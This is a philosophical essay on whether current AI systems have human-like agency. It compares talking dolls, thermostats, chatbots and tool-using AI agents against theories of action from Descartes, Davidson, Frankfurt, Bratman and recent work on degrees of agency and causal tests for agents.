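# Whether current AI systems have human-like agency: embodiment, causal reasoning and the ability to act

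## A talking doll, a chatbot and a person: what the question asks

Agency is the capacity to do things, rather than merely have things happen in or to oneself. A person exercises agency when raising an arm to greet a friend, but not when a nurse lifts the arm. Philosophers have studied agency mostly in adult humans, and more recently in infants and animals. The question now extends to computer systems because companies sell "AI agents", programs that write software or search through files with little supervision. Calling them agents does not settle whether they do things in the sense that a person does. Discussions of this question tend not to distinguish between having a body, reasoning about causes and being able to act.

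A typical modern talking doll contains a battery, a speaker, a chip with a few recorded phrases and a switch under the cloth of its belly. Squeezing the belly closes the switch, current reaches the chip, and the speaker plays "I'm hungry". The doll would play the same words whether or not there was food in the house, and even if a child had just held a spoon to its mouth. It has a body and a voice, but it doesn't keep track of food or make any decisions.

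Talking dolls are older than electronics. Thomas Edison's associates put one on sale in April 1890, with a small phonograph inside. *Things Enough for So Many Dolls to Say*, Feaster's history of the recordings, describes a sample from 1888 that played the words "I am tired and sleepy now". Each recording could hold about six or eight seconds of speech, according to the National Park Service's *Talking Doll FAQ*. Young women sat in stalls speaking nursery rhymes into the recording machines, but Edison's secretary credited their speech to the dolls, telling children who wrote in that the dolls were "learning to talk". The Henry Ford museum's *"Chatty Cathy" Talking Doll, circa 1963* describes a later doll with a pull string and a phonograph record. In 1960 it had eleven phrases, including "I hurt myself!"

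### Descartes' speaking machine

The French philosopher René Descartes had imagined almost exactly this toy three centuries earlier. In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), he grants that a craftsman could build a machine that utters words when someone touches it. If touched in one place, it might ask what we want; "if in another it may cry out that it is hurt". But he thought two tests would always show that such a machine was not a human being. Erion's *The Cartesian Test for Automatism* follows the philosopher Keith Gunderson in calling them the language test and the action test.

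The language test is whether the machine can arrange words in new ways to reply sensibly to whatever people say in front of it. In Descartes' view, magpies and parrots fail this test although they can utter words, while people born deaf and mute pass it by inventing signs. The action test is whether the machine can cope with situations in general. A machine might do many things as well as a person or better, but it would fail at others, and these failures would show that it had been acting from the arrangement of its parts and without knowledge. Descartes compares it to a clock, which measures time more exactly than any person can but has no reason. Excelling at one task is therefore not evidence of reason, and a machine would have to cope with a wide range of tasks to pass. Descartes calls reason a "universal instrument", useful on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement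 of parts for each action. He thought it impossible in practice to fit enough arrangements into one machine.

The argument depends on that premise about construction. The premise holds for the doll, which has one recording for each phrase, and for much ordinary software, but not for a language model, in which one network produces the replies to every question. Chai and Railton (2025), a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, note in *Agency in Humans and AI* that large language models generate fluent text in answer to an open-ended range of requests, which hand-built systems of rules never did to the same degree. So in everyday conversation, the language test no longer separates people from machines as Descartes expected. The action test is harder to score because the range he set for it, "all the occurrences of life", has no clear limit. Erion reads it as a test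 of common sense, which makes it more definite but still not easy to score.

Descartes treated failing his test as proof that a machine lacks reason. He did not need to work out what passing would prove, because he thought no machine could pass. One can still deny that a fluent machine reasons, but the argument must then rest on how the machine works. The philosopher Ned Block, for example, imagined a machine that looks up every reply in a stored list, and denied that it reasons.

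In a later remark, Descartes wrote that the soul could perhaps move the limbs if it sat in the body like a pilot in a ship, but that it must be joined to the body more closely to have sensations and appetites like ours. This bears on the doll's sentence in particular because hunger is an appetite. It seems to follow that a reasoner that merely steered a body could always use the word "hungry" correctly without ever being hungry.

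### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Larger models have billions of them. The model takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a score for every possible next piece of text, or token. Tokens are common words and fragments of words, and a model's vocabulary usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of them.

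Suppose the text so far is "The child has eaten nothing since breakfast, so she is", and suppose, to keep the sums small, that the vocabulary holds only "hungry", "tired" and "blue". The network converts the text into numbers, passes these through its layers and ends with a score for each candidate, say 5, 3 and 1. A standard formula then turns the scores, written z, into probabilities:

p(token i) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + e^(z_3))

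This gives "hungry" 86.7 per cent, "tired" 11.7 per cent and "blue" 1.6 per cent. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the procedure on the longer text. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds and ends when the software picks a special end-of-reply marker. A chatbot is this procedure applied to a text containing instructions from the company and the user's message, with the continuation shown on the screen as the answer.

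The weights come from training. Developers start with random weights, feed in real text and have the network assign probabilities to each next token. They then compute a penalty, −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. In the example, the penalty is 0.14 if that token was "hungry" and 2.15 if it was "tired". An automatic procedure shifts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and the developers repeat this over an enormous body of text. Further training usually follows. In one kind, people compare answers, and the training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. In another, the model attempts tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The weights then stay fixed during ordinary use.

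The squeezed doll's recording depends only on the switch, whereas the model's next word depends on the preceding text. Replacing "nothing" with "a large lunch" in that text would substantially change the odds of "hungry". The next word still depends on food only through words about food. If a chatbot produces the sentence "I'm hungry", the most likely explanation is that the preceding text made that sentence a probable continuation.

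People disagree about how much goes on between input and output. Chai and Railton call most current AI systems "essentially token-prediction machines", but they add that a layered network can hold higher-order patterns that work somewhat like categories or general rules and can support answers to "What if?" questions about new cases. They judge this ability "relatively shallow" so far. The phrase "token prediction" names the task on which developers first train the network but leaves open what the network has to compute to do that task well, so it does less to settle the disagreement than people on either side sometimes suppose.

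### How text becomes action

An AI agent is a language model in a loop with ordinary software called the runtime. The runtime runs the model's tool calls, stores its notes, sets its permissions and controls when it stops.

An office worker might ask such a system to find out why last night's backup failed and to fix it. The runtime assembles a text that contains the request and a description of the available tools, such as one that opens a file and one that runs a command. The model continues this text with a tool call, a line in an agreed format that names the tool for opening files and the file that holds the backup records. The runtime recognises the format, checks that the permissions allow the step, opens the file and adds its contents to the text. The model then continues from the longer text. The records contain an error about a full disk, so the next tool call is a command to delete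 old temporary files. The runtime may pause here for the worker's approval. If the worker approves, it runs the command and adds the result to the text. The loop continues until the model produces a reply with no tool call, or until the runtime reaches a limit on time or cost.

At every step the model has produced text, as a chatbot does. The same line on a chatbot's screen would have deleted nothing. It became an action because the runtime carried it out, and it is not obvious in advance how much of the result to attribute to the model and how much to the runtime. The model's next output depends on what happened when the runtime carried out the last step, whereas the doll would repeat its phrase whatever happened.

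Calling a system an "agent" doesn't settle whether it has human-like agency. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, points out that the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines AI as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions, but offers no defence of the premise that artificial systems are agents. By that definition, the backup program is an agent. Sceptics reply that this is a manner of speaking, like saying that detergent cleans stains or that volcanoes destroy villages.

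### Three capacities that come apart

Embodiment means having a body through which a system senses and affects its surroundings.

Causal reasoning means working out what would happen if one changed something, or what would have happened had something been different. It goes beyond noticing which things occur together. Radiators are hot on the days when frost forms on the windows, but turning off the radiators will not get rid of the frost. (How to calculate the effect of such a change from records alone is a subject in itself.)

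Here, a system has the ability to act if it can change something in its surroundings and the result affects what it does next. This definition is broad enough to cover simple cases. It does not assume that every system with this ability has agency, because that is disputed.

A thermostat has the ability to act in this thin sense. It compares the temperature at its sensor with a set value and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature and so affects what it does next. It does no reasoning about causes. If you hold a lit match near the sensor, the heating goes off even in a freezing room, because nothing in the device represents the difference between a warm room and a warm sensor. The gut bacterium *E. coli* also acts in this sense. It swims in short runs and changes direction by tumbling at random, and it tumbles less often when the concentration of certain nutrients has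 been rising over the last few seconds. On average this carries it towards food, and as far as anyone knows it doesn't consider what would happen if it did otherwise. Chai and Railton give the example of a sponge larva, which has only the precursor of a nervous system, yet swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. They contrast it with a grain of sand in the same current, which may follow a similar path but doesn't use its own resources to get anywhere.

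With a chatbot that has no tools, the pattern is reversed. If asked whether a doll would still talk without its battery, it will answer that the doll would not and explain why, but it cannot remove the battery. Someone may read the answer and do so, but then the chatbot has acted only through a person. A software agent can directly change files, accounts and other people's computers, but it has no physical body of its own. If its network connections counted as a body, every program on the internet would have one, and the word would no longer distinguish between them.

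A person with locked-in syndrome, which often follows a stroke in the brainstem, is awake and can think but can move little except the eyes. Some people with the condition spell out sentences by blinking as a helper reads out the alphabet. They reason, change their minds and make decisions about their own care.

| Case | Body | Reasoning about causes | Ability to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking doll | Yes | No | No; the result makes no difference to it |
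| Thermostat | A sensor and a switch | No | Yes, in one narrow loop |
| Bacterium | Yes, a living one | No | Yes |
| Chatbot without tools | No | Gives answers; whether it reasons is in dispute | Only through its readers |
| Software agent | No physical body of its own | Gives answers; whether it reasons is in dispute | Yes, through tools |
| Almost wholly paralysed person | Yes, a living one | Yes | Very little outward movement |

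If chatbots could not be agents because they cannot move anything, the paralysed person could not be an agent either. Wong counts deliberately thinking a problem through as a mental action, unlike having a solution turn up while the mind wanders. By that account, the paralysed person does a great deal. Anyone who denies that the chatbot is an agent must therefore name something else it lacks, perhaps a decision behind its words or a life that the decision concerns. Acting on feedback does not seem to be enough for agency, since the thermostat does so all day and hardly anyone would conclude that it has goals of its own.

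Putting capacities in the same object does not connect them either. Manufacturers now sell toys containing chatbots, which 23ABC's *When a toy becomes a friend* describes as generating replies "beyond prerecorded phrases". Such a toy has a body and can talk about causes. But if its body supplies only a microphone and a speaker, "I'm hungry" is no more a report of hunger than it was from the doll with the switch. *The Puppet's Voice* (Markov and Shtayn, 2026) traces a development from Edison's dolls to today's virtual assistants, in which the voice stops belonging to a source and becomes an effect of interaction. That may well be right about how people hear these voices, but the source matters for agency, and a recording is a very different source from a neural network.

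### Any agency, or the human kind

Whether a system has any agency and whether it has human-like agency are separate questions. Human-like agency means having what people have, which is goals of their own, plans kept over time, reasons they can give and revise, and responsibility for what they do. A bacterium might have some agency, but not the human kind. So showing that AI agents have some agency would do little to settle whether it is human-like, and listing the ways they differ from people does not prove that they have no agency.

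Wong notes that philosophers of action usually ask whether a piece of behaviour was something a person did, such as a deliberate kick, or something that merely happened to them, such as the jerk that follows a tap below the kneecap. They can start there because nobody doubts that healthy adults can act, whereas an AI system's ability to act is the very thing in question. We can tell whether an output comes from learning or from a faulty circuit, but, as Wong points out, this distinction alone does not show that the system is active in any substantial way.

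He also warns against assuming that all agency requires what adult human agency requires. A formerly prevailing view held that action requires reasons and reasons require language, which would mean that no other animal can act. Language models pose a different problem for this view, since they use language fluently but lack most of the capacities a bee has.

In Wong's account, one can investigate a system either by studying its internal organisation, as a physiologist would, or by watching its behaviour, as a field biologist would with a new species. For the doll, opening its back is enough to settle the argument. Researchers have studied language models a good deal in both ways and still disagree, partly because they disagree about what to look for. Consciousness, or whether it feels like anything to be such a system, is a separate question, and most of the dispute about agency can proceed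 without answering it.

The dispute has three main positions. Chai and Railton, among others, hold that agency comes in degrees, along several dimensions, and that some AI systems already have a certain amount of it. Others hold that an agent needs intentions and commitments of its own, and that an AI system's words and goals get their meaning only from the people who made or interpret it. Defenders of the enactive view hold that an agent needs a living body that it keeps alive through its own activity. Food matters to such an agent because without it the agent would die.

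## The view that agency comes in degrees and some AI systems have it

Animals with elaborate agency descend from organisms that had very little, and those developed from chemistry that had none. Anyone who thinks a thing either is or is not an agent has to say where in that line agency began, even though each generation hardly differed from the one before. In a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton instead treat agency as a set of capacities that a system can have to a greater or lesser extent. A system's "agential profile" is the extent to which it has each capacity. Even a low profile could help an early organism feed and reproduce, which in their view helps explain how richer kinds of agency could evolve.

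### Seven capacities

Chai and Railton's profile has seven entries:

1. Representation: detecting and representing features of the surroundings, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it.
2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals, and spending internal resources such as energy on reaching them.
3. Expectation: giving each available behaviour an expected value in the light of those goals.
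4. Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour, on the basis of expected value or something else.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: noticing that an outcome differs from what the system expected, and revising the expectation.
7. Autonomy: exercising the other six more or less without outside control.

The capacities support one another. Chai and Railton imagine someone asking an AI agent to buy a cinema ticket for a particular evening. The agent looks up what is showing, reads reviews, considers which films the person has liked, and buys a ticket, although nobody spelled out these steps. Without a representation of the person's tastes, it could not value one film above another, and without planning, it might buy the ticket before checking the time. More sophisticated agents also have capacities such as memory of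 particular events, self-reflection and the ability to regulate their conduct by norms.

Single nerve cells and motion-sensitive light switches are at the bottom of the range, with a fixed response to a stimulus and hardly any agency. The sponge larva is somewhat higher, as is a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room by moving around it, periodically checks the floor for dust, and turns itself on or off accordingly. Chai and Railton see "little theoretical or practical reason" to deny either of them some claim to be an agent, provided that one keeps their limits in mind. Their reason is that knowing what task the vacuum cleaner's behaviour serves is the easiest way to predict that it will go round a chair left in its way and still clean the floor. The drifting grain of sand has no task, so its movement can't be predicted this way.

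Many well-known AI systems, such as programs that recognise objects in photographs or predict the shapes of proteins, do not qualify as agents because they take no actions beyond classification and prediction. Chai and Railton describe a language model on its own as just a statistical model, and attribute more agency to the AI agents built on such models.

People still set most of the goals for these systems. A passenger chooses the destination of a driverless car, and the car controls only the route and the driving. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, found moves that no human had taught it, but it did not choose winning as its goal. Chai and Railton count this as a limit of present systems rather than a reason to deny them agency. They add that agents in nature, including people, revise their final goals.

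### Dung, Butlin and Floridi

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. A system has minimal goal-directedness if it seeks certain states in many kinds of situation and restores them when something disturbs them. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Dung attributes a goal to a system where doing so helps to predict or explain its behaviour. Bacteria and chess programs meet this standard, but a pocket calculator does not. It doesn't keep seeking any particular state, so saying that it "wants" the right answer doesn't help to predict or explain what it does.

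The more demanding kind of goal-directedness requires a system to represent how good outcomes would be and, separately, which actions lead to them. Psychologists look for this in animals with outcome devaluation experiments. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make that food unappealing. They watch whether the rat presses less even before it can learn that pressing now brings something unpleasant. If it presses less, its behaviour depends on the value of the outcome and not just on habit.

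Efficacy, the ability to affect the world without someone else's help, is not listed separately among the seven capacities. Dung gives a paralysed person with locked-in syndrome almost no efficacy but high values on every other dimension, so the person remains an agent. A chatbot without tools also lacks efficacy, and in Dung's view it lacks even minimal autonomy, because it is inactive until somebody sends it a prompt. Intentionality, the most demanding dimension, means acting for reasons. Dung holds that a system can do this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them.

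For planning, Dung draws on the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who argues that reinforcement learning can give a system a basic form of agency. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to collect more reward in total. Suppose a program in a maze gets 1 point for turning left. Turning right earns nothing at first, but leads to a room where the next step earns 10 points. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth, turning left is worth 1 and turning right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. With enough practice, the program learns to turn right. It has become sensitive to instrumental value, the value of an action as a means to something later. Dung accepts this as minimal planning, provided the system learned the connection rather than having it built in.

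Butlin makes a stronger claim about programs that also represent which states follow from which actions. He argues that these programs act for reasons, because they act on facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. Dung replies that this is only the demanding kind of goal-directedness again, and that a reason must belong to the system in some stronger sense. Butlin grants that philosophers often mean something more demanding by intentional action. His argument about instrumental value does not depend on that dispute. It also seems to extend to language models trained on long tasks with checkable results, where opening the right file earns no reward until the finished program passes its tests.

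The philosopher Luciano Floridi requires much less for agency. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier quotes his claim that ChatGPT and similar systems can act successfully without needing to be intelligent or to understand. Floridi calls them "intelligence-free agents". Van Lier objects that a person has to write a suitable prompt and judge the result, so any success is the joint work of the system and an intelligent person. That fairly described chatbot use in 2023, but it fits less well when an AI agent checks its own work and a person sees only the final result.

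Her other objection is to Floridi's definition of an agent. In earlier work with Jeff Sanders, he defined an agent as a system that initiates a change in its environment, and the two accepted that by this definition there is no difference between a man called Jan and an earthquake. Van Lier points out that "agent" then means no more than "cause". This is a good reason to reject such a broad definition, but it does not count against Dung or against Chai and Railton, because their accounts exclude earthquakes, which do not look for another way to reach a village when something blocks them.

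### A causal test for agency

People can disagree about how much a goal must help to explain a system's behaviour before the system counts as an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition that can be tested by experiment. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world in a different way. For example, a firm that sets its prices to make a profit would set them differently if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

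In 2023, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, illustrated the idea with the example of Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. An ordinary causal graph of his garden has one arrow, from the sprinkler to the grass. A mechanised causal graph adds a mechanism for each variable, which determines how that variable gets its value. The sprinkler's mechanism is Mr Jones's watering policy, and the grass's mechanism is how this kind of grass responds to water.

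| Arrow | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Sprinkler → grass | Watering affects how green the grass is |
| Watering policy → sprinkler | The policy determines when the sprinkler runs |
| Grass mechanism → grass | The kind of grass determines what water does for it |
| Grass mechanism → watering policy | Mr Jones waters differently if the grass responds differently |

The last arrow is the sign of agency because it means that the watering policy depends on how watering produces greenness, even though the watering happens first.

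To see why the policy would change, suppose that Mr Jones values a green lawn at 3 and the trouble of watering at −1. His present grass is green with probability 0.9 if he waters it and 0.2 if he does not. Watering is worth 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7 and not watering is worth 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so he waters. An experimenter then replaces the grass with a hardy variety that stays green with probability 0.8 without water, and tells him so. Watering is still worth 1.7, but not watering is worth 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, so he stops watering.

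The experimenter has intervened on a mechanism. The general procedure is to change one mechanism, hold everything else fixed, and see whether another mechanism changes in response. If it does, there is an arrow between them. The experimenter then checks that the response has to do with consequences by laying a plastic lawn, whose colour does not depend on water, and later exchanging the green plastic for brown. Mr Jones now has no reason to water one and not the other. If his policy stays the same, then he changed it earlier because of what water does to grass.

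The same method separates goals from means. Kenton and colleagues put an imaginary mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. It moves in the direction it chooses three times out of four and otherwise slips the opposite way. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 for choosing left. If the mouse instead slips three times out of four, the two probabilities swap and it should choose left, so its policy depends on how slippery the ice is. But if the experimenters make finding the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, its policy stops depending on the ice, which shows that its position was only a means and the cheese was the goal.

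An intervention on a mechanism has to last, and the system must have a chance to find out about it. With an animal, this means repeating the trial until its behaviour settles. Painting Mr Jones's lawn brown one night would not count, because it changes the grass's colour once without changing how grass responds to water. A reader commenting on *Discovering Agents*, the DeepMind post that introduced the paper, objected that people can change a policy after a single event, so the line between a variable and its mechanism is not always clear. That line is also hard to draw for language models.

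Kenton and colleagues' proof that their method finds the right graph assumes that agents always choose the best policy for their goals, which neither people nor language models do. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the graph leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position appears to be its goal. The test is still better than asking whether a system seems to have goals, because it specifies what to change and what to look for.

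### Applying the test, and which adaptation counts

The doll fails because it would go on saying "I'm hungry" even if that made children put it away in a cupboard. The manufacturer might well change the recording in next year's model, but then the manufacturer would have adapted, not the doll.

The thermostat fails too, although it responds to temperature. Kenton and colleagues imagine replacing the heater with a device that cools the room. The thermostat would switch this device on when the room was cold and keep it on as the room got colder. Its sensor would register the falling temperature, but no series of readings would make it reverse its rule. Its designers would have reversed the rule if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is considered together with the process that created it.

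They treat systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process adapts, since training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. After training, the learned policy is fixed and in general does not count as an agent. By this reasoning, a language model with fixed weights is not an agent either, because it would keep giving equally polite answers even if they began to make users angry.

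Yet a language model can respond to new information. If the text of a game states that the left key now moves the piece to the right, a capable model will choose the other key. MacDermott and colleagues noted in 2023 that language models "can be taught some things in the prompt". One could say that no policy has changed here, because the weights implement one rule that turns any text into an output, and the information about the keys is part of that text. Mr Jones can be described the same way. He has a standing disposition to water grass that needs it, and information about the grass is an input to that disposition. If this description does not stop him from being an agent, it cannot by itself rule out the model.

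An AI agent can learn of a change from the results of its own actions. Suppose someone alters the computer in the backup example so that the delete command moves files to a recycling bin on the same disk. The agent runs the command, and the runtime adds to the text that the disk is still full. The model may then find out where the files went and empty the bin. The agent would have adapted to a change in what its action does, without new weights or a designer's help. One such success would not be enough evidence. A proper test would include changes unlike any in the training text, and a version in which deleting files makes no difference to the backup, to see whether the adaptation then stops. How reliably deployed agents adapt would have to be measured.

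So adaptation can happen in the designer's office, during training or within a single context, meaning the text of one conversation or task. MacDermott and colleagues place adaptation on a scale of this sort, borrowed from Dennett, which runs from evolution through individual experience and planning to learning from others. A species may grow thicker fur over many generations, whereas a person who feels cold puts on a coat. They would also measure how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to how many kinds of change, so even the causal definition allows for degrees. (Later theorems connect adaptation of this kind with having a model of the world.)

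All of these kinds of adaptation can explain why behaviour suits a goal. Adaptation by a system's designer should not count when we decide whether the system is an agent. Otherwise the doll and any well-designed tool would be agents too. Adaptation during training explains where the system's tendencies came from, but it ends before anyone uses the system. Adaptation within one context should count. Some people with severe amnesia cannot form lasting new memories, yet they can change their minds during a conversation when they hear a good reason, and nobody concludes that they do not act. They cannot build on what they did last week, and an AI agent without stored notes has the same limitation.

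### Four systems on the seven capacities

The scores below are the writer's own, not Chai and Railton's. A 0 means the capacity is absent, and a 3 means it is roughly at the level of an ordinary adult.

| Capacity | Doll | Thermostat | Language model, fixed weights, no tools | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Goal-directedness | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Expectation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
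| Decision-making | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Planning and self-monitoring | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Learning | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Several of these scores are open to dispute. The AI agent gets only 1 for expectation because a model can write out a comparison of its options without that comparison determining its choice. It gets 1 for learning because what it learns during a task is lost afterwards unless the runtime keeps a record, though someone who gives more weight to stored notes might give it 2. The thermostat gets 2 for autonomy because it runs for years without anyone's help, though this may seem generous given how little it can do.

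Under Dung's rule for comparing profiles, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. In this table, the AI agent ranks highest and the doll lowest. The rule doesn't rank the thermostat against the language model, which seems right, because the thermostat scores higher on autonomy and the model scores higher on most of the other dimensions.

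### Whether the view lets in too much

If a vacuum cleaner is an agent, the word may seem too broad to be useful. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, defend a threshold for agency against philosophers who want to speak only of dimensions and degrees. Like Wong, they reject thresholds so high that most animals would fall below them. But they see a difference in kind between having some agent-like qualities and being an agent, because we treat agents differently. For example, people stop leaving mugs on tables when they live with a cat that pushes things off. We rely on machines but do not trust them. If language models were agents like us, we might let them act unsupervised, but if they only resemble agents, we should keep fail-safes in place.

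They define an agent as a system that things can be "up to", and it does not have to be alive or conscious. What an agent does depends on three factors: its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can interact with its surroundings, which it can extend), and its external environment. Its actions also change these factors. An agent must also form new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned from others to crack open food with a stone may begin trying to crack open other objects. The initial goals can come from outside the agent, as the monkey's came from evolution.

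Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil then looked at two systems from 2023. Coscientist, a language model connected to a web search, technical documentation, a program runner and laboratory equipment, could plan and perform chemical experiments. Its repertoire was limited to those four tools, and its memory reset after each experiment. The other system was a simulated town whose characters each kept a record of their experiences, drew conclusions from it and made daily plans. When one character invited others to a Valentine's party, some accepted and changed their plans, and three of them invited more guests. These characters fitted the model inside the simulation, although they sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or made events up. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language-model systems of the time were not yet agents in the real world, but that a combination of the two designs might be.

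That verdict is now dated. Those who reached it expected that suitable systems might exist by the time their article appeared, and Chai and Railton write in the July 2026 version of their paper that most modern AI agents already have components for memory, tool use and continual adaptation. It remains doubtful whether such agents meet the requirement of new goals. The backup agent forms the goal of emptying the bin, but only as a step towards finishing its task, and it drops that goal when the task is done, whereas the monkey goes on cracking things open.

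Defenders of degrees can reply that including thermostats does not make a profile less useful, because a thermostat's low scores would show that it shouldn't be trusted with decisions. A yes-or-no answer would put the thermostat in the same class as either a cat or a spoon. Dung adds that one can always derive a yes-or-no answer from a profile, but not the reverse. For fail-safes, the scores for planning and for the ability to affect the world directly matter most, and a system that scored high on them could need careful supervision whether or not it passed van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's test.

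This reply largely succeeds, but it involves a bigger concession than it may seem to, because Dung also has a threshold, below which a system without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent at all. The dispute is therefore about where to put the threshold and how much should depend on it. Some would put it far higher, such as Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), who call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" in *Transforming Agency* and deny that it has autonomous agency. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil are also right that adding up capacities is not enough, and Chai and Railton's remark that the seven work together suggests the same. A box containing a thermostat, a chess program and a chatbot would score respectably on most of the list but would still not be one agent.

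A profile also contains little information about where a goal came from. Mr Jones might water his lawn because a neighbour asked him to, but he would want other things even if nobody had ever asked him for anything, whereas the backup agent's loop starts only when someone sends it a request.

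## The view that an agent needs intentions and commitments of its own

A person who deletes old files to make room for a backup usually does so because she wants the backup to run and believes the disk is too full. Many philosophers think that acting for reasons like these separates the things we do from the things that merely happen to us. If they are right, we cannot tell whether the backup agent acts from its capacities alone. We also need to know whether it wants or believes anything, and whether its plans and promises are its own or only look that way to the people who read them.

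### Acting for a reason

The most widely accepted theory of action goes back to Donald Davidson's essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Davidson explained an action by its "primary reason", a desire for some end together with a belief that the action will achieve it. For example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Larry might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it, which would justify the trip just as well. Davidson held that if Larry went for the haircut and not for the soda, this is because only the desire for a haircut and the belief that went with it caused him to go.

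The distinction matters for AI agents because they are good at producing justifications. The backup agent can write that it deleted a file because the disk was full, and that may be an excellent reason to delete it. By Davidson's standard, the agent acted for that reason only if the reason helped cause the command.

Davidson also held that an action can be intentional under one description but not under another. If I flip a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alert a burglar, I turned on the light intentionally, but I did not intentionally alert the burglar. Similarly, someone who deletes temporary files might unintentionally destroy the only copy of a colleague's draft.

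Even when a fitting belief and desire cause a behaviour, it may not be intentional, as Davidson himself showed. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he believes that loosening his hold would achieve this. The belief and desire so unnerve him that his hands loosen. They have caused the movement they would justify, yet the climber did not let go intentionally. So the belief and desire must cause the behaviour "in the right way", and philosophers have not agreed on what that way is.

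One proposal is that the behaviour must adjust to the circumstances. A climber deliberately letting go would move his hands differently if the rope were sticky, and would try something else if he noticed a safety latch fastening the rope to his hips. The unnerved climber's hands would not adjust to either. An AI agent can meet part of this condition, for instance by finding and emptying the recycling bin after a delete command frees no space. But this shows only that its behaviour adjusts in the right way, and Davidson's theory also requires that a belief and a desire cause the behaviour.

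### Who moves the spider's legs

Harry Frankfurt thought this theory was wrong about what makes a movement an action. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), he compared a spider walking along the ground with one whose legs make similar movements because a boy has tied strings to them and is pulling. Only the walking spider is acting. The lecture notes *Mind and Reality Lecture 11* reconstruct his argument as follows. The contrast between acting and being moved is the same in spiders as in people. Spiders have no intentions, so intentions cannot explain the contrast in spiders, and therefore cannot explain it in people either. Frankfurt concluded that action is behaviour that an agent guides while it is happening, whatever came before it.

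The contrast may not be the same in both cases. Spiders may also have intentions, since some jumping spiders reach dangerous prey by a long detour, which looks much like planning. "Guidance" needs explaining too, because a web guides a spider's steps and a road guides a driver, but neither the web nor the road is the agent. In Frankfurt's own example of guidance, a driver coasting downhill touches nothing because he is content with the car's speed and direction. He still guides the car because he can correct it if necessary. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that philosophers should stop trying to repair the causal theory and build on this idea of control.

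The spider test is useful for AI agents because we can apply it without first deciding whether they have beliefs. If the office worker dictates every command and the model only copies each one into the format that the runtime expects, the worker is guiding the action. Ordinarily, though, the worker asks only for the backup to be fixed. The model's output then determines which commands run, and it changes when a command fails. A worker who watches and could stop the process also guides it, like the coasting driver, but more loosely. There is therefore a fair case that the AI agent guides what it does. But the case for a spider is at least as strong, so this is a long way from human-like agency.

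### Caring about one's motives and keeping to a plan

Frankfurt had earlier tried, in a 1971 essay, to say what distinguishes persons from other agents. He described an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. The second want is a second-order desire, a desire about another desire. Frankfurt contrasted the addict with a "wanton", who has desires and may reason cleverly about how to satisfy them, but does not care which of them wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* summarises his view as the claim that only persons reflect on and care about their motivations. Even if the backup agent does want to free some disk space, it could still be a wanton, however well it reasons about how to do so.

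Michael Bratman's account of human agency concerns how people plan over time. Suppose that someone can take one holiday this year and likes Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally. Further comparison will not settle where to go, but deciding on Daytona Beach will. The traveller can then book a hotel, and friends can arrange to visit. These arrangements fail if the traveller reopens the question every morning, so an intention has to resist reconsideration to some extent. Intentions must also be consistent, because someone who intends to go but never intends to take any of the necessary steps does not have a working plan.

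Bratman later added what he calls self-governing policies, which determine which desires a person treats as giving reasons. Someone might have a policy of not treating anger as a reason when answering letters. In Bratman's view, such policies have the authority to represent the agent because they unify the person's life over time and express the person's own standpoint.

These accounts can be combined with Davidson's. Alfred Mele argues that the causal theory explains intentional action in general, and that leaving out the more refined kinds of agency found in people doesn't count against it. On this view, a cat that stalks a bird because it wants to eat has agency, and so does a spider that guides its own legs. Frankfurt adds another feature to those already listed for human-like agency, caring about which motives one acts on, and Bratman explains how plans can bind one's later self.

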